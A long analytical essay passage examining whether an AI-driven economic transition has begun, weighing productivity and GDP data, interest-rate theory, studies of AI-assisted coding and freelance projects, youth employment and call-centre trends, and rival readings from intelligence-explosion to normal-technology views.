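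Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is closer to what we want to know. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of its rise over the year to the third quarter, which BLS revised to 2.4 percent on 8 December. In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, when the economy was rebounding from lockdowns.

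The average over several years is more informative:

| Period | Annual growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| **Since 1947** | 2.2 percent |
| **Late 2007 to late 2019** | 1.5 percent |
| **Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026** | 2.3 percent |

Productivity has grown 0.8 points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle. That is a meaningful improvement, but it only brings growth back to its long-run average, and the period begins three years before ChatGPT. The improvement could also be due to chance. If annual growth typically varies by 1.4 points, as in the earlier example, an average over nearly seven years has a standard error of about 0.54 points. The improvement is about one and a half standard errors, below the usual threshold of two, even before we allow for uncertainty in the previous cycle's average.

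The most favourable figure in the release is for nonfinancial corporations, whose productivity rose 5.0 percent over the year, while their profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. Greenspan found a similar combination of healthy margins and heavy spending on technology persuasive in 1996, and it is a reason to take a possible speed-up seriously. But prices were fairly stable then, whereas the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation reached 3.8 percent in October 2026. Nonfinancial corporations also include companies that sell chips and cloud computing, so part of the gain may come from supplying the AI boom. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent over the year.

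### Spending on AI and gains from using it

GDP counts the construction of a data centre whether or not its computers ever do useful work. If American workers build one for $1 billion, GDP rises by about $1 billion that year. If the owner then fills it with $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and GDP doesn't change because the accounts subtract imports. The benefit from using AI comes later, if firms that rent the servers produce more with the same staff and equipment.

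So far, spending on AI is much easier to see than its benefit. In *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a first estimate that spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter. Growing inventories of unsold goods added 1.6 percentage points to GDP growth. Trade subtracted 3.3 points, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, attributes some of the surge in imports to chips for AI.

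It is hard to say how much AI investment added to growth. The rise in equipment spending overstates AI's contribution because much of the equipment was imported. For this reason, the economist James Hamilton calls the net contribution "more modest" in Econbrowser. AI also affects growth indirectly. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) thinks richer households are spending some of their stock market gains, which are due in large part to AI. He also argues that the boom is drawing construction workers and materials away from other projects. Investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025.

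The build-out also affects Stanford's indicators, because the lab values equipment at current prices. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after decades of decline. If computers made up 20 percent of all business equipment, a 13 percent rise in their price would raise that share to 22 percent even with no new machines. In Nordhaus's theory, computing takes over because it keeps getting cheaper, so a share that rises because of a chip shortage is not evidence for the theory, even though the indicator moves in the predicted direction.

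An investment boom can also end before the technology raises productivity. Goldman Sachs economists wrote in late October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom", according to Lichtenberg. If they are right, GDP growth could slow in 2027 even while firms get more out of AI. Heavy construction could also keep growth up for another year while firms gain little from using AI. Productivity in industries that buy AI but don't sell it would distinguish these possibilities better than total GDP. Nordhaus's test for hidden gains took a similar approach, looking for a productivity acceleration outside information technology.

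### What interest rates should do if investors expect a transition

Output and productivity figures describe the past, but bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates should rise well before a transition if investors expect it.

The argument rests on a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

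r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The term ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later. The term θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

If you expect to be 10 percent richer next year, a dollar will be worth about 10 percent less to you then. You have little reason to save and may prefer to borrow, so lenders will demand a higher return. Suppose ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is 1 percent, and θ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, is 1. Expected growth of 2 percent then gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, while expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. Chow and colleagues define transformative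 AI by growth of more than 30 percent a year, which would imply a rate above 31 percent.

Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 5 percent annual risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to the rate. We therefore can't infer from a high rate whether investors expect abundance or disaster, but rates should rise if they expect either one soon.

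Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. These bonds pay a real interest rate, meaning a return on top of inflation, so economists don't have to guess what inflation investors expected. Higher real rates were followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The evidence is limited, since the American data start only in 1999 and many of the 10- to 20-year periods overlap. They also found support for the link in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries.

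*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong about it. Using bond rates as a test has the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong, unlike most people who make predictions about AI.

Long-term interest rates are less sensitive to a possible boom than the simple formula suggests. Suppose investors are certain of 2 percent growth for ten years, followed by 10 percent growth for twenty. With the same values of ρ and θ, a 30-year bond should pay about 8.3 percent a year above inflation. If they give this boom only a 10 percent chance, and otherwise expect 2 percent growth throughout, the rate is about 3.3 percent, barely above the 3 percent they would demand if they expected no boom. A bond's payment is most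 valuable if the boom never comes and people stay comparatively poor, so the bond's price mostly reflects that possibility. Moderate interest rates are thus good evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but they don't show that investors think it very unlikely.

### Why rates have risen, and why they might fall

The yield on 10-year US government bonds rose by about 1 percentage point in the year to October 2026, according to Baker. Even if expectations of faster growth explained the whole rise, the formula with θ equal to 1 would imply only about one extra percentage point of annual growth, which would be valuable but far short of a new growth regime.

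Other causes are at least as plausible. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push up rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. Baker describes the common view that AI spending accounts for most of the rise, but he is inclined to doubt it and suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. That expectation is reasonable, because inflation is well above the Fed's 2 percent target. Goldman Sachs was forecasting a quarter-point increase in December. Higher expected inflation also raises the yield on ordinary bonds, though not the real yield used in the test. Heavier government borrowing, including for the war with Iran, might have contributed too.

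One way to isolate the effect of AI is to look at how bond yields move when AI news arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

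This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument seems to predict. In the simplest model, it would mean that good news about AI led investors to expect slower consumption growth or to think an extreme outcome such as extinction less likely. Both are hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including one in which AI makes the government's finances look safer and another in which its gains go to wealthy households that save most of their income.

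In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, annual growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The simple Ramsey rule treats everyone as one average person who shares in the growth. If most of the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, others may expect to become poorer and want to hold safe bonds, which pushes rates down.

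Interest rates therefore have a similar weakness to the capital-to-output ratio, because economists disagree about which way AI should move them. Still, if real long-term bond rates rose to 8 or 10 percent and neither inflation nor government finances could explain the rise, investors would probably be expecting something extraordinary. Rates near their historical range, however, are only modest evidence that no transition is coming.

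### The productivity J-curve

People who believe that the transition has begun explain in two main ways why the statistics show little sign of it. One is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford lab, described with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms have to reorganise before they gain much from a new technology, as factories did with electric motors. The accounts record the cost of this effort but mostly don't count the results as investment.

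Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of output a year. It moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI, and its sales drop to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the firm is creating something valuable. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 workers are back at their usual jobs, and output reaches $11.5 million. Productivity now appears to have risen 28 percent from its low point. This overstates the true gain because the earlier figures understated productivity. On a chart, the dip and recovery look like a J.

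Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that total factor productivity in 2017 was almost 16 percent higher than the official level once they counted hidden investment related to computers and software. The J-curve could easily hide a modest speed-up for several years, but not the start of explosive growth. To hide one extra point of growth every year, hidden investment must increase by another 1 percent of GDP every year. Hiding 5 extra points a year for three years would take an increase equal to 15 percent of GDP, roughly as much as American businesses now spend on all their buildings, equipment and software.

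If the J-curve explanation is right, the productivity dip should also end, starting with the firms and industries that adopted AI earliest. If those early adopters still show no gain after several years, the J-curve is no longer a good explanation, so people who rely on it should say how long they expect the dip to last.

### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

Kokotajlo rejects GDP as a guide for a different reason. He thinks it might rise only after the point of no return, which would be too late to be useful. The AI systems that matter most might produce very little for sale. For example, a company could keep its best model for its own research, or a government could use one for military planning.

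This is a sound reason not to wait for GDP to change before preparing, but it doesn't make ordinary growth figures evidence that a transition has begun. Suppose you think such figures are 90 percent likely if the transition has started and 97 percent likely if it hasn't. Seeing them should then lower a 50 percent belief in the transition to about 48 percent. The change is small because, under Kokotajlo's assumptions, GDP is a poor test.

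Growth figures can't support the claim that the transition has begun if the person making it would say the same whether growth was flat, falling or booming. Kokotajlo's argument therefore has to rest on evidence that could count against it, such as whether AI research is accelerating or whether governments can still restrain the companies. Anyone who dismisses a decade of ordinary growth because growth is too slow a signal also can't cite 4.3 percent growth in one good quarter as proof.

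## Looking for change in jobs, firms and everyday use

National statistics average over thousands of kinds of work, so the effects of AI should appear earlier in particular firms and occupations. For AI to change the economy, people have to use it, firms have to produce more as a result, and firms then have to need different workers. The first step has clearly happened, but the second is weaker because much of the extra work people do with AI never becomes a finished product. So far, effects on employment are visible mainly among young workers and in a few occupations.

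### Why user counts say little

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI. But a user count doesn't distinguish someone who asks one question a week from someone who hands over most of a job to AI.

Suppose half of all workers use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week and get 50 percent more done in those hours. Total output rises by 1.25 percent. If everyone else starts using AI in the same way, the gain doubles to 2.5 percent and the number of users can't rise any further. If the original half use it for 20 hours a week instead, the gain is 12.5 percent, although the user count hasn't changed.

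*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, found that the heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output of code changes. Average users gained between 5 and 26 percent, and light users gained nothing. Some of this difference may arise because productive developers have more work to give to AI.

Hours of use are therefore a better measure than the number of users, but they become misleading once AI can work alone, because a person may spend one minute giving instructions for a task that takes the AI all afternoon. The share of tasks that people do with AI avoids this problem. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to Claude. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by researchers there and at the Budget Lab at Yale, compares these data with estimates of where AI could save time and finds little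 correlation. Coding and writing dominated the Claude data, partly because Claude has a reputation for being good at them.

The amount of work that AI does from start to finish is probably the best measure of how deep the change is. About half of the chatbot use in Anthropic's data helped people with their work instead of replacing it. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77 percent of tasks were automated, but firms build such connections mainly to automate things. We would learn more from the share of a firm's whole workload that it delegates to AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026.

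### From more code to finished software

In June 2025 that company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they go in. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

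To isolate AI's contribution, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. By this measure, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came to all the developers at once in early 2026, so AI's effect could be anywhere from 1.5 times to the full doubling. Two stricter methods gave smaller average gains, of 14 and 18 percent, and neither was clearly distinguishable from chance, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Overall, the evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

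Developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company's total volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, with automated review taking the place of the missing human review. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but some defects take longer to surface.

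Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later steps in the chain, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

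| Stage | Output compared with similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 times |
| **Files changed** | 3.9 times |
| **Commits (saved bundles of changes)** | 2.8 times |
| **Pull requests** | 2.5 times |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 times |
| **Releases** | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks. Each stage of development combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

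If code and human effort matter equally at one stage, the standard formula for its output is (½·code⁻³ + ½·effort⁻³)^(−1/3), with both starting at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent. Better coding tools can't raise output past that limit, but tools that take over the human part can. The company in the other study was trying to do this with automated review.

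Old code may be another bottleneck. He and colleagues found that AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was only 12 percent, which could be due to chance. Similarly, electric motors did little for factories built around steam power.

The last bottleneck may be getting customers to use new products. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online marketplaces and found that the number had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store but barely in SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

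The figure for releases could understate the gain, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. The marketplaces also leave out software that firms write for themselves, where a lot of AI's value could lie. Even so, anyone who infers economic change from the amount of code AI writes will overestimate the change, probably by a lot.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do a complete paid job. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

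In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is a large rise in thirteen months, but it doesn't mean that AI could replace 41 percent of freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical work or dealing with people, take time to show results, or are hard to judge on their website, such as programming the parts of a service that users never see. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The freelancers also supplied instructions they knew were sufficient, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft.

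Someone also has to check whether the AI succeeded. Suppose running an AI agent and checking its work costs $20, and the client hires a freelancer for $200 whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying AI first costs $215 on average, more than going straight to the freelancer. At 41.3 percent it costs about $137. In this example, trying AI first is cheaper once the success rate rises above 10 percent, so demand for freelancers could change quite suddenly even if AI improves steadily. If clients can't reliably recognise a failure, the threshold is much higher.

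### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence that AI is affecting employment, first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. ADP, a payroll company, gave them monthly records from a fixed set of American firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up, then split the ranking into five groups.

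Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

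Firms created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, without dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. Basic pay hardly changed, although the records exclude bonuses and shares.

The Budget Lab at Yale tracked the share of American workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and compared the pace of change with the early years of computers and the internet. According to Brookings, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people did not come increasingly from those jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's June 2026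 assessment again found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment.

These results are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point difference in growth for those workers amounts to at most 1.2 percent of the whole sample. The Yale researchers say their method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one.

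A more serious problem is that the gap looks much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. So the effect in office industries is more believable than the national size of the gap. Goldman Sachs also found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation in rich countries, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to the Korean news report *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* (이, 2026).

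### Rival explanations for the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs might explain why firms stopped hiring. Testing this requires comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates but differently exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for interest-rate sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some effects on office jobs. But the gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising.

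Overhiring is another possible explanation, because technology firms recruited heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. If it explained the whole gap, the gap should disappear when we leave out technology firms and computer occupations, but it hardly shrinks. A correction should also stop once employment is back to normal. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose 13 points during the pandemic and then fell about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, which were over by November 2022, look like a correction, but the remaining 17 or so need a different explanation.

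Exposed young workers also fell behind in jobs that firms can't easily move abroad, such as bank tellers and receptionists. This counts against offshoring, and against remote work as the main cause. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll records, so the result seems to depend on which data are used.

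Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt exposed occupations most because they employ the most graduates. But AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, would be a better test, but the ADP records are anonymous, so nobody can match them to data on which firms adopted AI.

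### Call centres

Data from one country can't show whether missing jobs have moved abroad. Call centres are a useful case because firms have been moving them abroad for decades. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

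The Philippine industry reports the opposite. According to The Straits Times, employment in its contact centres and related office services grew 3.7 percent in 2025, adding about 60,000 workers to reach 1.68 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Philippine one covers more than call centres and ends earlier. Revelio also builds its estimates largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may not have.

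Both figures could still be right. If firms had only moved jobs from the United States to Manila, American employment would have fallen and Philippine employment would have risen, but the world total would have stayed about the same. American employment did fall: Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official figures of 2.859 million customer service representatives in 2023 and 2.753 million more recently, also a change of 3.7 percent. But the world total fell too, so offshoring can't be the whole explanation.

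Revelio Labs finds that call-centre jobs in middle-income countries grew in step with other office jobs before ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while the others kept growing. Interest rates and a weak economy don't easily explain this split, because they should have hurt other office work too. Overhiring during the pandemic is harder to rule out, but job losses from correcting it should fade with time, and the latest quarter had the steepest fall so far.

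That leaves AI as a likely cause of part of the decline, but the Philippine growth shows why the effect of AI on jobs is hard to predict. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. A firm with the same number of problems to solve would then need 13 percent fewer staff. If lower costs brought in 19 percent more work, it would instead need 3.7 percent more staff, which matches the growth the Philippine industry reported. AI can also encourage offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier.

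If Philippine call-centre employment falls in the next few years, AI may not be the cause, because American politicians have proposed laws to keep call centres in the United States. About three-quarters of the industry's clients are American, according to Manila Bulletin (2025), and the rest are in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. If American restrictions cause the decline, employment serving the other clients should hold up. If AI causes it, employment serving both groups should fall, and the number of problems each worker resolves should rise.

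### What a transition and ordinary adoption would look like

Ordinary technologies also eliminate occupations, so shrinking call centres wouldn't prove that an AI transition had begun. A transition would differ from ordinary technological change more in how fast it spreads between kinds of work, and in whether people who lose one kind of job can find another.

| Evidence | Early transition | Ordinary adoption |
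|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Delegated work keeps growing quickly after user numbers level off | AI remains mostly an aid for particular tasks |
| **Software** | Releases and their use catch up with coding as AI takes over the later stages | People remain the bottleneck, and releases rise slowly as firms reorganise |
| **Whole projects** | Clients hand over projects soon after AI can do them | Test scores rise much faster than the amount of work clients hand over |
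| **Young workers** | The gap spreads to experienced workers, and dismissals rise | The gap stops widening, and young people find work in other or new occupations |
| **Occupational mix** | It changes much faster than in the computer era | It changes at about the pace of the computer era |
| **Call centres** | Employment falls in the Philippines too, while the number of problems resolved grows | Staff move to harder cases, and total employment falls slowly or settles |

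One of these signs, a widening employment gap among workers in their late twenties, could easily mislead. In June 2026, employment of people aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 5 points behind the least exposed fifth, too little to distinguish from chance. This gap will probably widen even if AI never threatens experienced workers, because people whom firms did not hire at 23 will be missing from the same occupations at 27. A rise in dismissals of experienced workers would be better evidence that the effect is spreading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, but in their data the rate at which people leave or lose jobs has fallen since 2022 in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

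## Weighing the evidence against three rival readings

Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, national statistics show no break in trend, and employment has weakened mainly among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. People can accept all of this and still disagree about whether a transition is under way, whether one is still ahead, or whether AI is a normal technology.

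These readings overlap unless we define them narrowly. "Under way" means AI's help with research has already begun to compound and will continue to until it changes the wider economy. "Still ahead" means this will probably happen within twenty years, but today's speed-up will level off first. "Normal technology" means people and institutions will set the pace throughout.

### The case that the early phase is under way

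Clark holds the broad version of this reading, in which science as a whole is starting to speed up. Cotra's version covers only AI research, which makes it easier to check. She expects the speed-up to compound, so if researchers already do a year's work in about a month, they should soon need even less time. She thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

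The next two years should show whether she is right about compounding. Suppose Anthropic's pace is now twice the old one. If the pace drops back, by late 2028 the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in two years. If the pace stays doubled, that figure will be four years, and if it keeps doubling every year, nearly nine. Even a capabilities index with uneven steps could probably distinguish four years' progress from nine.

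Mowshowitz reads the same assessment as showing progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. He also says the scenario might not happen, because the companies could stop, governments could stop them, the estimates could be wrong, or research could hit a bottleneck.

This reading has a known mechanism and a measurement that fits it, and it doesn't require any change in GDP yet. But the measurement comes from one company, and a single doubling could be a one-off gain.

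### Naam's case that the feedback is too weak

Naam, a technologist and novelist, foresaw the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries, so he is not habitually pessimistic about technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

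As a simplified example of such a shortfall, suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement one-fifth as large. The original improvement and all those that follow from it then add up to 1.25 times the original. If each is only one-tenth as large as the last, the total is 1.11 times the original. Progress sustains itself only if each improvement produces another at least as large, and it accelerates by itself only if each produces a larger one.

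*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI ability should speed up research less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

An older post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, shows how strong diminishing returns could be. If a machine's intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, its growth is barely faster than linear. A machine that scores 10,000 on an intelligence scale would improve only four times as fast as one that scores 10. The post argues by analogy with chess that such returns are plausible for machine design, but says that nobody knows.

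Naam's claim about acceleration is partly out of date, because METR published its estimate for Anthropic six weeks later. Smith reports a version of his case, from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that the estimate doesn't undermine. They accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more in research spending, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That doesn't rule out an explosion, since AI could add research labour faster than ideas get harder to find. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

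He is also arguing against a runaway process, and he expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. His argument therefore counts heavily against Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, but much less against Clark's claim, which requires only a lasting speed-up.

### The case that the transition is still ahead

Many of those who take an intelligence explosion most seriously describe it as a future event. They include Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors, who in September urged governments to act, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats it as something to get ready for.

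The best reason to place the transition in the future is that people still do the parts of AI research that are hardest to automate. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last few tasks, so today's gains could be real and still be small compared with what follows full automation.

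The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to learn those last tasks soon. In passages Smith quotes, he says AI research is like mathematics because in both fields AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks that once AI matches the best human researchers, better algorithms will come "radically faster".

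The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a training method can take a large experiment, and removing people does not shorten the experiment. The two models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method also produced results far short of the method people had devised.

People who expect a transition but give no date can also keep expecting it whatever happens. The economist John Quiggin mocks this habit in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), where he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. He reviewed Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity in 2005 and says it already contained nearly all of today's claims. But Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045, so his date has not passed. The evidence has also changed since 2005, when no computer was settling famous problems in mathematics.

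### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor introduced this reading in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than to a separate species that might outgrow human direction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that normal doesn't mean mundane, and warned that anyone who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. Their thesis is mainly about what happens after a capability exists, when companies have to build products around it and people have to change how they work.

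In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the text of a July conference talk, Narayanan calls AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution". That is a forecast of transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition, which sets no deadline. His dispute with Clark and Cotra is therefore about the speed of the change and what controls it. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects future jobs to be radically different.

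The latest statement of the position is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they are starting a research organisation to study the bottlenecks between capabilities and their effects. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test, cutting discovery to almost nothing still leaves six years of testing, so development is only 1.7 times as fast. They start their analysis from this bottleneck and ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could shorten the trials.

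They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They ran initial tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians, also supports them, observing that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". This is weak support, because we would expect adoption to look ordinary at this stage on any of the readings.

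One reply is that the comparison with electricity fails if AI keeps acquiring abilities. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI still fails at, then train on the recordings. This is a good challenge to anyone who assumes AI will always fall short at open-ended work. But AI would not take every job as soon as it could do them all, and Kapoor and colleagues are mostly concerned with the interval between the two.

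A better objection is that AI can help with its own adoption. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them, AI agents can rewrite a firm's software and help retrain its staff. That should shorten the interval, though agents can't grant themselves legal permission or make customers trust them.

Other critics say the normal-technology thesis has become too flexible. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees company heads handing most big decisions to AI. The post asks why anyone would call that normal. The label is misleading, but evidence could still prove the thesis's claim about speed false.

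The next table gives some observations that would help to tell the readings apart.

| Reading | What to expect by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Under way** | Anthropic's pace keeps rising while its computing power grows at the usual rate, and its rivals speed up too | Anthropic's pace falls back, or its rivals still measure steady progress |
| **Still ahead** | AI takes over more research tasks, but progress stays near today's pace and people still choose what to study | Progress keeps accelerating while people do essential parts of the work, or full automation adds little speed |
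| **Normal technology** | Firms and occupations change at about the pace of the computer era, even as test scores soar | Most large firms hand whole departments to AI within a year or two of its being able to do the work |

### Smith and Williams on what matters

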